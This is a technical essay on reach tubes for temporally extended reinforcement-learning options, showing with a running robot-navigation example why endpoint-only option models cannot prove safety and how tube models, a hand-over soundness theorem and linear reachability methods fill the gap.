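# Reach tubes for options: bounding every state a temporally extended action can visit

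## Options, endpoint models and the states they leave out

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions to take in an environment. An *option* is an action that lasts many time steps, such as "drive to the next junction" rather than "turn the wheel two degrees". A *reach tube* is a set that provably contains every state a system can visit during some span of time. Engineers compute reach tubes to show that an aircraft or a robot stays clear of danger. A planner that combines options usually models only where each option ends, so a plan can look safe even if the system passes through a forbidden state on the way. Attaching a reach tube to each option lets the planner check the states in between, but this takes more computation and loses some precision.

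### Options and how they run

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action, and a reward after every step. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Every action in an MDP takes exactly one step, which suits brief movements better than long activities such as journeys.

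Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, added longer actions with as little new machinery as they could. Their construction became, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the most widely used formalism for temporally extended actions. An option is a triple $(I, \pi, \beta)$:

- $I$, the initiation set, contains the states where the option may start.
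- $\pi$, the low-level policy, chooses the basic actions while the option runs.
- $\beta$, the termination condition, gives for each state the probability that the option stops on arriving there.

One example from Sutton and colleagues is a robot that docks with its battery charger. The initiation set holds the states in which the charger is in sight, the policy steers the robot to the charger, and the termination condition $\beta$ equals 1 once the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. A basic action is the special case in which $\beta$ equals 1 everywhere. Sutton and colleagues also allowed the policy and the termination condition to depend on everything that has happened since the option began. Such *semi-Markov* options can time out, for instance after six seconds, which is impossible if termination depends only on the current state.

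The standard way of running options goes by the name *call-and-return*. As Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, describe it, a high-level policy picks an option, the option's own policy acts until termination, and the high-level policy then picks again. High-level decisions therefore come at irregular times. An option that leads out of a room may take three steps from a spot near the door and fifteen from the far corner. Sutton and colleagues proved that an MDP with a fixed set of options, each run to its end, is a semi-Markov decision process, the established name for a decision problem whose actions take varying amounts of time. The theory of planning in such processes then carries over to options. (They also studied an interrupting mode, in which the agent drops an option midway if switching promises a higher return.)

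### The multi-time model

To plan with options, a planner needs a prediction of what each one does. The prediction that Sutton and colleagues took from the theory of semi-Markov processes has two parts. The first is the expected reward collected on the way, with each later reward counting for less by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The second covers the transition. For an option $o$ that starts in state $s$, it is

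$$p^o_{ss'} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, p(s',k),$$

where $p(s',k)$ is the probability that the option ends in $s'$ after exactly $k$ steps. They called this a *multi-time model*, because it combines outcomes at many possible durations into one number for each pair of states.

Expanding $p(s',k)$ shows what happens to the states in between. Write $P_\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that one step under the low-level policy leads from $x$ to $y$. For an option whose policy and termination depend only on the current state, and with $s_0 = s$,

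$$p(s',k) = \sum_{s_1,\dots,s_{k-1}} \left[\,\prod_{i=1}^{k-1} P_\pi(s_i \mid s_{i-1})\,\bigl(1-\beta(s_i)\bigr)\right] P_\pi(s' \mid s_{k-1})\,\beta(s').$$

The product is the probability of one path that continues through $s_1,\dots,s_{k-1}$ and stops at $s'$. The next sum runs over all such paths, so the intermediate states do not appear in the result. A path through a minefield and a path around it are added into the same total if they have the same start and end states. The second sum, over $k$, combines different durations, so the result does not determine how long the option took. For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$, certain arrival after two steps gives 0.81, and so does arrival after one step with probability 0.9.

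This loss of detail is the reason for using the model. In the best-known example from Sutton and colleagues, an agent moves through a grid of four rooms, and each room has two options, one for each of its hallways. The model of such an option has only two non-zero entries for nearly every starting cell, one per hallway, however many cells the agent crosses. When the goal was in a hallway, planning with these options found accurate values for every state in two rounds, while planning with single moves had reached only the cells within two steps of the goal. If the option models are correct, following the plan achieves the expected return that the planner computed.

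The reward part of the model depends on the path, so it can include a penalty for entering an unsafe state. But it stores only the expected total, from which a planner cannot tell a rare collision from routine fuel use. Ignoring discounting, a penalty of 100 incurred once in a thousand runs lowers the total by 0.1, the same as a fuel penalty of 0.1 on every run.

### Abstract states and two models of outcomes

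A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so a table cannot have an entry for every pair of states. The usual solution is to group states. *Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions* (2025) gives a typical definition, which divides the state space into finitely many disjoint regions and uses one *abstract state*, or cell, to represent all the concrete states in each region. If options serve as the transitions between cells, the high-level model becomes a finite graph that a planner can search.

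Jothimurugan, Bastani and Alur (2021), in *Abstract Value Iteration for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, built a model of this type, the *abstract decision process*. Its states are subgoal regions that a user supplies, such as the doorways of a building. The regions must not overlap, but they need not cover the whole space. Each option starts in one region and terminates on entering any other. For a concrete start state $s$ and a target region $B$, the transition entry is

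$$p^o_{sB} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, p(B,k),$$

where $p(B,k)$ is the probability that the option ends somewhere in $B$ after exactly $k$ steps. This is the multi-time model again, with a region where the end state used to be.

Grouping creates a difficulty of its own, because an option may work well from one state of a region and badly from another. In their example a robot that cannot reverse stands in a doorway. If it faces the next room the transition is easy, and if it faces the other way the same transition costs far more. Jothimurugan and colleagues therefore keep two numbers per transition, the smallest and the largest value of $p^o_{sB}$ over all start states $s$ in the region, and do the same for rewards. Let $\varepsilon_T$ and $\varepsilon_R$ be the largest gaps between the upper and lower numbers, and $n$ the number of regions. If $n\varepsilon_T < 1-\gamma$, the plan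 that is best under the lower numbers falls short of the best possible choice of options by at most

$$\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon_R + n\,\varepsilon_T}{(1-\gamma)\bigl(1-(\gamma+n\,\varepsilon_T)\bigr)}.$$

The condition is strict, since with ten regions and $\gamma = 0.99$ the transition gap has to stay below 0.001. For safety, it matters more that neither the worst case nor the guarantee covers the states the robot visits between two regions. The worst case ranges over every state where the option may *start*, and the guarantee concerns the return.

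One of their experiments comes close to the problem. After training options in a building of nine rooms, they put an obstacle in the middle room, and the option from region 4 to region 7 drove the robot into it. They kept the old options, re-estimated the bounds from a small number of new samples, and got a plan that went through other rooms. The repair worked because the collision changed the sampled outcomes and rewards. If the obstacle had instead been a patch of floor that the robot could enter but was not allowed to, with no penalty in the reward, the robot would still have arrived in region 7, and the estimates and the plan would have stayed the same.

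The second example is closer to reach tubes because it computes with sets. *Goal Space Abstraction in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Reachability Analysis* (Zadem, Mover and Nguyen, 2023) introduces GARA, an algorithm that learns its partition of the state space instead of taking it from a user. Let $R_k(G,G')$ be the set of states the system can be in after $k$ steps if it starts anywhere in cell $G$ and the low-level policy aims for cell $G'$. GARA looks for a partition in which this set lies either wholly inside $G'$ or wholly outside it. If the set straddles the boundary, some states of $G$ lead to the target and others do not, so the algorithm splits $G$ in two and repeats the test on each half.

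To find $R_k$, Zadem and colleagues train a neural network that takes the current state and the target and predicts the state $k$ steps later. A verification tool called Ai2 then approximates the set of all outputs the network can produce for inputs in $G$. This method handles a whole cell at once, which is an advance on sampling single runs. But the network predicts only the state at step $k$, so neither the computation nor the stored result includes the states at steps 1 to $k-1$.

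*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) describes a "forward-tube" method that builds a chain of sets, each containing all states reachable from the previous one in $k$ steps. When $k$ is greater than 1, the chain bounds the system only at every $k$-th step, so despite the method's name, it is a series of reachable sets at separate times rather than a reach tube in the sense used here.

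### Safety along the way

A *safety property*, in the simple form that matters for options, requires that the system never visits an unsafe state. If $U$ is the set of unsafe states and $x(t)$ the state at time $t$, an option that runs from time 0 to time $T$ is safe when

$$x(t) \notin U \quad \text{for all } t \in [0,T],$$

for every permitted start state. One bad instant violates the property, and nothing the system does afterwards can mend it. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a dissertation on robots that follow instructions, makes the distinction with a household errand: reaching the sofa while avoiding some region is a different requirement from merely ending up at the sofa. An *endpoint model*, meaning any model that records only where and perhaps when an option ends, can settle whether $x(T)$ lies in $U$. About earlier times it is silent.

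A small example, used throughout, shows the failure precisely. Its geometry comes from the navigation task in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which gives the results of a yearly friendly competition between tools that verify neural-network controllers. A robot starts in the square where $x$ and $y$ both lie in $[2.9, 3.1]$. For six seconds it must avoid an obstacle that fills the square $[1,2]$ in both coordinates, and at the sixth second it must be in the goal square, $[-0.5, 0.5]$ in both coordinates. The benchmark robot also has a heading and a speed, and a neural network steers it. For now, we treat the robot as a point whose velocity the policy sets directly every 0.2 seconds, so a six-second option takes 30 steps.

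Two options both stop at six seconds. The first drives straight, moving 0.1 left and 0.1 down in each step. From the centre of the start square, its position at time $t$ is $x = y = 3 - t/2$, which lies in the obstacle from $t = 2$ to $t = 4$. Other start points shift these times slightly, but the robot is inside the obstacle between 2.2 and 3.8 seconds from every start point. The second option goes around the obstacle. It moves 0.2 left in each of the first 15 steps, along the top of the map, and then 0.2 down in each of the last 15. On the first leg $y$ never drops below 2.9, and on the second $x$ never exceeds 0.1, so the robot is always at least 0.9 away from the obstacle.

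Both options subtract 3 from each coordinate in 30 steps, so a robot that starts at $(3+a,\,3+b)$ ends at $(a,b)$. The multi-time model of each option assigns $\gamma^{30}$ to that end state and 0 to all others. If the only reward is for being in the goal at the end, the reward parts of the two models are also equal.

The abstract models cannot distinguish the two options either. Suppose the abstract decision process uses the start and goal squares as regions and lets the option run for its full six seconds. All start states then behave alike and the gaps $\varepsilon_T$ and $\varepsilon_R$ are both zero, so the bound of Jothimurugan and colleagues on the loss of return is zero for both the option that hits the obstacle and the one that avoids it. The test in GARA also gives the same result for both options, because the set each reaches after 30 steps is the square $[-0.1, 0.1]$ in both coordinates,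 well inside the goal. These models are exact, but the information they contain does not determine whether an option satisfies the safety property.

### What a reach tube adds

Some methods do check the states along an option's path. In *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025), a manoeuvre may start only if a prediction model finds no unsafe state during its execution, and the driver program repeats the check at every time step. The check is only as reliable as the prediction model. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) learn from experience the probability that an entire option will run safely, which they define as the expected product of the safety probabilities of its steps. An option with twenty steps that are each 99% safe is therefore about 82% safe. In one of their driving simulations, learning these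 estimates during training cut safety violations by 87% compared with the same learner without them, but a learned average cannot prove that no violation will occur.

Another repair keeps the endpoint model but adds one bit to the state, which switches to 1 when the robot first touches the obstacle and never switches back. The straight option now ends with the bit at 1 and the detour with the bit at 0, so their outcomes differ. This is correct, but it saves no work, because proving that the bit is still 0 at the end requires examining every state along the way. The bit also tracks only one obstacle, so if somebody puts a crate on the robot's route, the analysis has to start again from the dynamics.

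A reach tube is a set certain to contain every state the system can visit from the option's start to its end, whichever permitted state it starts from. A *tube model* of an option stores this set alongside the possible end states. To check safety, the planner tests whether the tube intersects the unsafe set. If it doesn't, no run of the option can violate the safety property.

The exact tube for the detour is an L-shaped band, 0.2 wide, that runs along the top of the map and down the left side. It misses the obstacle, while the straight option's tube is a diagonal band that passes through the obstacle. If a new crate appears on the top route, the planner has to run one more intersection test, using a tube it already has.

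Exact tubes are rarely available for a robot controlled by a neural network, so in practice the computed tube is larger than the true one. A safety proof based on the larger tube is still valid, because the tube contains every state the robot visits. But the extra states can make it impossible to prove that a safe option is safe. For example, the square $[-0.1, 3.1]$ in both coordinates is also a valid tube for the detour, but it covers the whole obstacle, so the detour fails the check with this tube.

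## What an abstract option model must contain for a safety proof

A tube model stores two sets for every abstract state $c$ and every option $o$ that may start there:

- $\mathrm{End}(c,o)$ contains every state in which $o$ can end if it starts anywhere in $c$.
- $\mathrm{Tube}(c,o)$ contains every state that the system can visit while $o$ runs, including the first and the last.

Both sets may contain extra states, but neither may omit a state that belongs in it. The planner may use $o$ in $c$ only if $\mathrm{Tube}(c,o)$ and the unsafe set $U$ share no states. In the running example, this condition allows the detour and rules out the straight option, although both have the same End, the square $[-0.1, 0.1]^2$.

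The model needs to store End separately, even though the tube already includes the end states, because the two sets have to meet different requirements. *Symmetry-based Abstraction Algorithm for Accelerating Symbolic Control Synthesis* (Sibai, Huriot and colleagues, 2024), the closest published relative of the tube model, computes controllers for a model ship that has to dock without hitting anything. It divides the ship's states into grid cells and records, for each cell and control input, which cells the ship might visit during a fixed period and which it might occupy at the end. All the visited cells have to avoid the obstacles, but only the end cells have to lie in the target. If a single set served both purposes, the cell where the ship starts would always count as a possible next cell, and the planner could never prove that the ship gets from there to the target.

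The search for a plan uses the same two records. The algorithm that Sibai and colleagues start from works backwards from the set of target cells. It repeatedly adds every cell that has at least one action whose possible end cells are all already in the set and whose visited cells touch no obstacle. The search stops when a round adds nothing new. Their actions hold one control input constant for a fixed time, but the search works equally well if each action is an option with its own low-level policy.

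### The soundness theorem

Let a plan assign to each cell either an option or the instruction to stop. Whenever an option ends, the controller finds the cell that contains the current state and follows the plan. Suppose there is a collection $C$ of cells with three properties:

1. Every state in which the system may start lies in a cell of $C$.
2. If the plan assigns option $o$ to a cell $c$ in $C$, then $\mathrm{Tube}(c,o) \cap U = \emptyset$.
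3. In the same case, every state of $\mathrm{End}(c,o)$ lies in a cell of $C$.

The last property is the *hand-over condition*, which requires every possible end state of one option to lie where the next may safely start. When this and the other properties hold, the system never visits an unsafe state while the plan runs, however many options it executes.

The proof is by induction on the number $n$ of finished options. The claim is that no unsafe state has occurred during these $n$ options and that the system is now in a cell of $C$. For $n = 0$, no option has run, and the start state is in a cell of $C$ by property 1. Suppose the claim holds for $n$, and let $c$ be the current cell. If the plan stops there, nothing remains to prove. Otherwise, it runs an option $o$ from some state in $c$. Every state visited while $o$ runs belongs to $\mathrm{Tube}(c,o)$, which contains no unsafe state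 by property 2. The end state belongs to $\mathrm{End}(c,o)$, so the system is again in a cell of $C$ by property 3. The claim therefore holds for $n+1$.

A safety proof that proceeds one option at a time covers every moment of the run only if a finite time cannot contain infinitely many options. A controller that runs every option for at least one sampling period meets this condition.

*Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) proves a theorem of this form for a small autonomous race car. Its tracks consist of five kinds of segment (a straight, two ordinary turns and two sharp turns), each with an entry region and an exit region. The theorem requires that the car gets from any state in the entry region to the exit region in finite time, that every state on the way is safe, and that every exit leads into the entry region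 of whichever segment comes next. A proof for each kind of segment then covers every track built from them, however long. The tube model has the same advantage, because the number of tubes depends on the number of cells and options, not on the length of the plan.

"Sound" has another meaning in parts of the planning literature. Cui, Kuang and Liu (2022), in *Automatic Verification of Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning*, call an abstract model sound if its solutions always translate into solutions of the original problem. They match each high-level action to a low-level program by comparing the situations before and after the program runs, and they require the program to terminate. They put no condition on the situations in between, so soundness in this sense is not enough for the safety properties considered here.

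### Five premises and the objections to them

The theorem depends on End containing *every* outcome, including failures. The docking option described earlier also stops if the robot loses sight of its charger, so those states belong in End. Even a planner with good estimates of the outcomes needs a proven superset, because estimates from samples can leave out rare outcomes. In a worked example from *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Peper, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) draw 10,000 random states of a simulated unicycle and record which cell each one leads to. This lets them certify, with 95% confidence, that the record contains every transition that accounts for at least 10% of random draws. Rarer transitions may be missing, and one missing transition is enough to invalidate the induction. At worst, an unnecessary end state makes the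 planner reject a safe option.

Tube must enclose the continuous motion, including the motion between time steps. Some standard abstractions, including the one in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (2015), describe the system only at sampling instants, and a check at those instants can miss a collision. Suppose the detour starts from a smaller square, $[2.95, 3.05]$ in both coordinates. At the first instant $x$ lies between 2.95 and 3.05, and one step later it lies between 2.75 and 2.85. A thin fence that fills the strip from $x = 2.88$ to $x = 2.92$ touches neither set, so the check finds no collision, although the robot drives through the fence in every run.

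The proof also assumes that the option stops. A learned policy might drive in circles without ever meeting its termination condition, in which case a tube computed for six seconds covers only the beginning of the run. The usual remedy is a time limit, after which the controller ends the option whatever state the system is in. The set End must then include every state in which the limit can take effect. If safety is the only concern, a tube that covers all future time also works, although the plan can't continue if the option never stops.

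Peper and colleagues discuss a related problem in models with cells. If some states of a cell are still inside it after one step, the cell gets a transition back to itself, and the analysis has to allow for the system staying there forever. Deleting this transition without proof is one of the typical errors they list. Their test encloses all the next-step states of the cell in a box, keeps the part of the box inside the cell, and repeats this on that part. If nothing is left after $K$ rounds, no run can stay in the cell for $K$ steps, so the transition can be deleted.

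Any proof about a physical robot also assumes that the model of its dynamics covers what the robot really does. No equation describes a real machine exactly, so the model usually includes a set of possible disturbances, and the tube has to cover all of them. Sibai and colleagues treat water currents this way. In the running example, suppose wheel slip adds an error of up to 0.05 units per second to each component of the velocity. Over six seconds the robot can drift by 0.3 in each coordinate, so the detour's End grows to $[-0.4, 0.4]$ in both coordinates, which still fits in the goal square, and the distance to the obstacle is at least 0.6 instead of 0.9. If the error is twice as large, the tube still misses the obstacle, but End grows to $[-0.7, 0.7]$ and no longer fits in the goal. The theorem cannot establish the assumed bound on wheel slip, and the guarantee no longer applies if the real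 error exceeds it.

The model must also include perception. The race car in the study by Ivanov and colleagues can use a laser scanner instead of exact knowledge of its position, and a neural network predicts from the scan which kind of segment the car is in. Because a wrong prediction may make the car use the wrong controller, they verify the controllers and the network together, without assuming that the predictions are correct. A tube model must likewise include perception errors if the robot can misjudge which cell it is in, because the plan could then assign it an option whose tube doesn't start where the robot is.

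The theorem covers only requirements that a single bad state can violate. Many requirements about order or deadlines can be put in this form by adding a clock or a memory of past events to the state. This does not work for a requirement that something must *eventually* happen, because a run that has not met it so far may still do so later. Such a requirement needs a separate proof of progress, which is why the theorem of Ivanov and colleagues requires the car to reach each exit region.

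### Why a failed check does not prove danger

A tube can overlap the unsafe set merely because it is too large, as the square tube for the detour does. Overestimates can also arise where one option ends and the next begins. Suppose the computed End of one option overlaps two cells, although every real run ends in the first. The planner must still prepare for the second cell. If every option that starts there has a tube that touches the obstacle, the plan fails because of a cell that the robot never enters. Peper and colleagues call a transition that no real run can make *spurious*, and they describe a standard way to investigate a failed check. The method follows the suspicious path from cell to cell, starting with the states of the first cell. At each step, it computes the possible next states and keeps those that lie in the next cell on the path. If no states are left, no real run follows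 the path. In that case, the method splits a cell along the path, so that the model can separate states it had treated alike, and repeats the check.

This procedure can prove that a path is safe, but it cannot easily show that one is unsafe. The sets of next states are usually over-approximations themselves, so any states left at the end may also be artefacts. Showing that an option is dangerous requires an actual run of the model from a permitted start state into the unsafe set. Ivanov and colleagues look for such runs by simulation before they attempt a proof. If the simulations find no violation and the proof fails, the option's safety is unknown, and a cautious planner must avoid the option.

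### Interruptions

So far, every option has run to its end. In the interrupting mode that Sutton and colleagues studied, the agent may drop an option midway, and the next option starts from the current state. If an interruption can come at any moment, such as when an operator presses a button, every state in the tube is a possible end state. The hand-over condition must then hold for Tube instead of End, so every cell the tube touches must belong to $C$. With this change, the same proof works.

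The change adds considerable work, because the plan now needs a safe continuation from every point along the way. The point robot in the running example can always continue safely by standing still. The benchmark robot needs some distance to brake from its current speed, so its braking option needs its own tube from every state where the robot may be interrupted.

Interruptions by the planner are much easier to handle. The controller can switch only when the current state lies in a cell of $C$. The next option then starts from a state the plan already covers, so the induction needs no further check. An agent can always wait for such a state if it is switching because a better option has become available, but often can't if it is reacting to an emergency.

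### Moving obstacles

An obstacle that moves makes the unsafe set depend on time, and a single set of visited states is then too coarse. A *flowpipe* keeps the necessary detail. It is a tube that consists of a sequence of sets $\mathrm{Tube}_1, \mathrm{Tube}_2, \dots$, each covering one short time interval. Let $U_i$ contain every position that the obstacle may occupy during interval $i$. The option is safe if

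$$\mathrm{Tube}_i \cap U_i = \emptyset \quad \text{for every } i.$$

One can also merge all the tube sets into one set and all the obstacle sets into another, then check that the two do not overlap. This flattened check is also sound, but it reports collisions that cannot happen. Suppose a cart crosses the detour's top route between $x = 0.5$ and $x = 1$, and is on the route from 4 to 5 seconds after the robot sets off. The robot uses this stretch only between 1.9 and 2.6 seconds. The flattened tube contains the stretch regardless of time, so the flattened check rejects the detour, while the time-indexed check accepts it.

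Adding a clock to the state fits this into the theorem. The cart then fills a fixed region in space and time, and End includes a range of end times as well as end positions. However, the method is limited because uncertainty about timing accumulates from one option to the next. If each option takes between four and six seconds, the second option's start time is uncertain by two seconds and the sixth option's by ten. A cart that crosses once every ten seconds could then be on the route at any point of the sixth option, so the time index no longer helps.

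### The order of events

Some requirements concern order, such as "visit A before B". The flattened tube cannot establish this, since it may overlap both regions without showing which comes first. It cannot even show that the robot visits A, because its overlap with A may consist entirely of added states.

For a proof, the model must label the tube over each short interval $i$, $\mathrm{Tube}_i$, as entirely inside a region, entirely outside it, or partly inside and partly outside. The robot is certain to visit A before B if some $\mathrm{Tube}_i$ lies entirely inside A and every set up to and including $\mathrm{Tube}_i$ lies entirely outside B. For example, let A be the square around the top left corner of the detour, with $x$ in $[-0.5, 0.5]$ and $y$ in $[2.5, 3.5]$, and let B be the goal. Between 2.8 and 3 seconds the tube has $x$ in $[-0.1, 0.3]$ and $y$ in $[2.9, 3.1]$, which is inside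 A. Until then $y$ has never been below 2.9, so the tube has not come near the goal.

Sibai and colleagues apply the same caution to grid cells. They count a cell as part of the target only if it lies wholly inside the target, but as part of an obstacle if it touches one. Labels also have to hold between sampling instants. *Computing finite abstractions with robustness margins via local reachable set over-approximation* (2015) proves this by showing that the motion during each interval stays inside a slightly enlarged copy of the cell, and using labels that are valid throughout that copy.

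Once the labels are reliable, adding one bit of memory to the state turns the requirement to visit A before B into a safety property. The bit switches to 1 when the robot has certainly visited A. Being in B while the bit is 0 is unsafe, and the theorem applies to the enlarged state.

### When endpoints are enough

For one class of options, End alone is sufficient. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses *φ-relative* options, where φ is the function that maps each concrete state to its abstract state. Such an option starts in one abstract state and terminates when the policy leaves it. If the abstract states are the rooms of a building, each option starts in a room and ends when the agent leaves that room. *Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) uses the same type of option and defines the *exit states* of a cell as all states outside it that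 the system can reach in one transition from inside.

All states before the last one then lie in the cell $c$ where the option started, and the last one lies in End. The set

$$\mathrm{Tube}(c,o) = c \cup \mathrm{End}(c,o)$$

is therefore a valid tube that nobody has to compute. If $c$ contains no unsafe state, the planner only needs to check End.

This works directly if time advances in steps, as in an MDP. A robot that moves continuously and checks for termination every 0.2 seconds may have left its cell by the time it checks. At the detour's speed of one unit per second, it can be up to 0.2 units outside, so the planner must also check a margin of that width around the cell.

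Each cell must also lie entirely inside or entirely outside the unsafe set. A room with a forbidden patch of floor in the middle is not a safe cell, and End cannot show whether an option crosses the patch. Making the patch a separate cell solves this, but the rest of the room may then need several cells, each with its own options and hand-overs. The doorway regions of Jothimurugan and colleagues cannot serve as cells, because their options travel through space that belongs to no region.

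### Older devices from planning

Automated planning already lets an action impose conditions on the time between its start and its end. PDDL2.1, Fox and Long's language for describing planning problems with time, has *durative actions*, which last for a while as options do. According to the language's definition, *PDDL2.1* (2011), the author of a problem marks each condition of such an action as "at start", "at end" or "over all". An "over all" condition has to hold throughout the action. In one example, a crane loads cargo onto a truck. The truck has to stay in place throughout, but the crane only needs to be holding the cargo at the end, so it may put the cargo down and do something else in the meantime.

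An "over all" condition applies to an interval that excludes both endpoints, so the truck can drive off at the instant loading finishes. To make a condition hold at the endpoints too, a modeler has to state it three times, for the start, the interior and the end. A tube already includes both endpoints. It has to, because a collision can happen at the moment of hand-over.

In the running example, "stay out of the obstacle, over all" would state the safety property correctly, but the planner needs information about the states in between to check it. In the basic version of PDDL2.1 this is easy, because values change only at the start or end of an action. The language also allows continuous change, and finitely many checks still suffice if quantities change at steady rates and the conditions are linear. For example, if a fuel level falls steadily and is above zero at the end of a flight, it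 was above zero throughout. *PDDL2.1* warns that with non-linear change, a condition can hold at both ends of an interval and fail in the middle. The same can happen with obstacles even when the motion is a straight line, as in the straight option, because "outside the square" is not a linear condition.

*Angelic semantics*, which Marthi, Russell and Wolfe introduced for hierarchical planning, resembles the tube model more closely because it describes actions by sets of states. It describes a high-level action, such as "go to the airport", by the set of states the agent can reach through at least one way of carrying it out. In practice, the planner approximates this set with a larger set that contains it and a smaller set within it. If the larger set contains no goal state, the plan cannot succeed. If the smaller set contains a goal state, at least one way of carrying out the plan succeeds.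 The semantics is called "angelic" because the agent makes the remaining choices in its own interest.

In a safety proof, the low-level policy is fixed, and only the exact start state and the disturbances remain open. The agent chooses neither, so the proof must hold for all their possible values. The larger set can serve as End because it includes every possible outcome. The smaller set does not help, because one good outcome does not rule out a bad one. Neither set describes the states visited along the way.

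Vega-Brown and Roy (2018), in *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning*, extended the idea to continuous motion and restored information about the path. Their abstract actions are sets of whole paths, for instance all paths that stay in one region and end in another. If the first region is safe, so is every state along the way, for the same reason as with φ-relative options. For each action, however, they store a lower and an upper bound on the cost of getting from one set of states to another. When they chain two actions, they can add the upper bounds only if the end set of the first lies wholly inside the start set of the second. If the two sets merely overlap, they can add only the lower bounds, because the second action might not be able to continue from where the first ended. The hand-over condition requires containment for the same reason.

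## Enclosing continuous motion between two instants

To compute Tube and End, an algorithm has to follow a whole set of start states through continuous time. Let $X_0$ be this set and $x(t)$ the state at time $t$. The *reachable set at an instant* $t$, written $R_t$, contains every state that the system can be in at exactly that time. Over an interval, the reachable set is the union

$$R_{[a,b]} = \bigcup_{t\in[a,b]} R_t.$$

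For an option that runs from time 0 to time $T$, Tube has to contain $R_{[0,T]}$, whereas End only has to contain $R_T$. We write $\Omega_0, \Omega_1, \dots$ for the pieces of a flowpipe.

Sets at separate instants can miss a collision even if each set is exact, as in the example of the thin fence. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a four-rotor drone that has to follow a planned route inside a safety corridor. In the paper's sketch, the drone is inside the corridor at every sampled time but briefly crosses its edge in between. The curve is a schematic drawing, not a recorded flight, but the path it shows is not unusual. Sampling more often shortens the excursions that can go unnoticed, but it cannot rule them out unless something bounds the motion between samples.

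In their own method, Schilling and colleagues compute two sets for each control period. One contains every state the system can visit during the period, and the other contains every state it can be in at the end, so they are the Tube and End of a very short option. The drone's policy is a decision tree, which uses a series of yes-or-no tests on the state to pick one of eight actions, then holds that action until the next period. By chaining the sets over 30 periods, they proved that the drone stays in its corridor and reaches the goal.

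### Linear motion

The calculation is simplest for a linear system, $\dot x = Ax$, where the matrix $A$ gives the rate of change of the state. A system that starts at $x_0$ is at $e^{At}x_0$ at time $t$, where

$$e^{At} = I + At + \frac{(At)^2}{2!} + \frac{(At)^3}{3!} + \cdots$$

The reachable set at time $d$ is therefore exactly $e^{Ad}X_0$. The convex hull of $X_0$ and $e^{Ad}X_0$, the smallest convex set that contains both, approximates the set of states in between. It includes the straight line from each start state to the state it reaches, but real trajectories curve and can leave the hull. *Reachability Analysis of Large Linear Systems with Uncertain Inputs* (2017) explains that the algorithm has to correct for the assumption that trajectories are straight.

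Le Guernic and Girard (2010), in *Reachability analysis of linear systems using support functions*, give a correction that needs only two numbers. Let $\|A\|$ be the largest factor by which $A$ can lengthen a vector, and $r_0$ the largest norm of any state in $X_0$. With $B$ for the ball of radius 1 around the origin and $\oplus$ for adding every element of one set to every element of another, the first piece of the flowpipe is

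$$\Omega_0 = \mathrm{hull}\bigl(X_0,\; e^{Ad}X_0 \oplus \alpha B\bigr), \qquad \alpha = \bigl(e^{\|A\|d} - 1 - \|A\|d\bigr)\, r_0.$$

The formula enlarges only the far end, and a short calculation shows why this is enough. At time $t$, a point moving along the straight line would be at $x_0 + \frac{t}{d}(e^{Ad}x_0 - x_0)$. If we subtract this from the true position $e^{At}x_0$, the first two terms of the series cancel, which leaves

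$$\sum_{k=2}^{\infty} \frac{t^k - t\,d^{k-1}}{k!}\, A^k x_0.$$

Because $t$ lies between 0 and $d$, the numerator is at most $t\,d^{k-1} = \frac{t}{d}d^k$ in magnitude, so the sum has norm at most $\frac{t}{d}\alpha$. The hull leaves a margin of exactly this size around the straight line at time $t$, growing from 0 at $t=0$ to $\alpha$ at $t=d$.

Suppose $A$ rotates the plane about the origin at one radian per second, so that $\|A\| = 1$, and every start state is within distance 1 of the origin. The enlargement $\alpha$ is about 0.005 for a step of $d = 0.1$ and about 0.149 for $d = 0.5$. A step five times as long needs almost 29 times the enlargement, because $\alpha$ grows roughly with the square of the step. A point at distance 1 travels along an arc, which is farthest from the straight line between its endpoints halfway through the step. The gap there is $1-\cos(d/2)$, or 0.00125 for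 the short step and 0.031 for the long one. The formula allows $\alpha/2$ at that moment, or 0.0026 and 0.074, each a little over twice the actual gap.

Later pieces take much less work. A state visited during the second interval is the state that the system reaches exactly $d$ after some state visited during the first. The algorithm can thus obtain each new piece from the last by a matrix multiplication:

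$$\Omega_{i+1} = e^{Ad}\,\Omega_i.$$

Only the first interval needs the hull and the ball. A full turn in the example takes 63 pieces at $d = 0.1$ and 13 at $d = 0.5$. Rotation preserves lengths, so the excess stays the same from piece to piece, but other matrices can stretch it. Le Guernic and Girard also treat systems with an unknown disturbance at every moment, such as wheel slip. The disturbance adds a term to the far end of the first piece and to every later piece.

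The point robot in the running example keeps a constant velocity within each step, so its path is straight and the hull needs no enlargement. The first piece of the detour's flowpipe is the hull of two squares, the rectangle $[2.7, 3.1] \times [2.9, 3.1]$. With the smaller start square, it covers $x$ from 2.75 to 3.05, which includes the thin fence at 2.88 that the check at sampling instants missed.

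### How long each step should be

Shorter steps give tighter tubes. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) lists three sources of excess in its algorithm for linear systems: the allowance for curvature, the simplified shape that encloses the hull, and the allowance for inputs that vary within a step. All three shrink to zero as the step does. But shorter steps also produce more pieces, most of which may be too far from any danger to need that precision.

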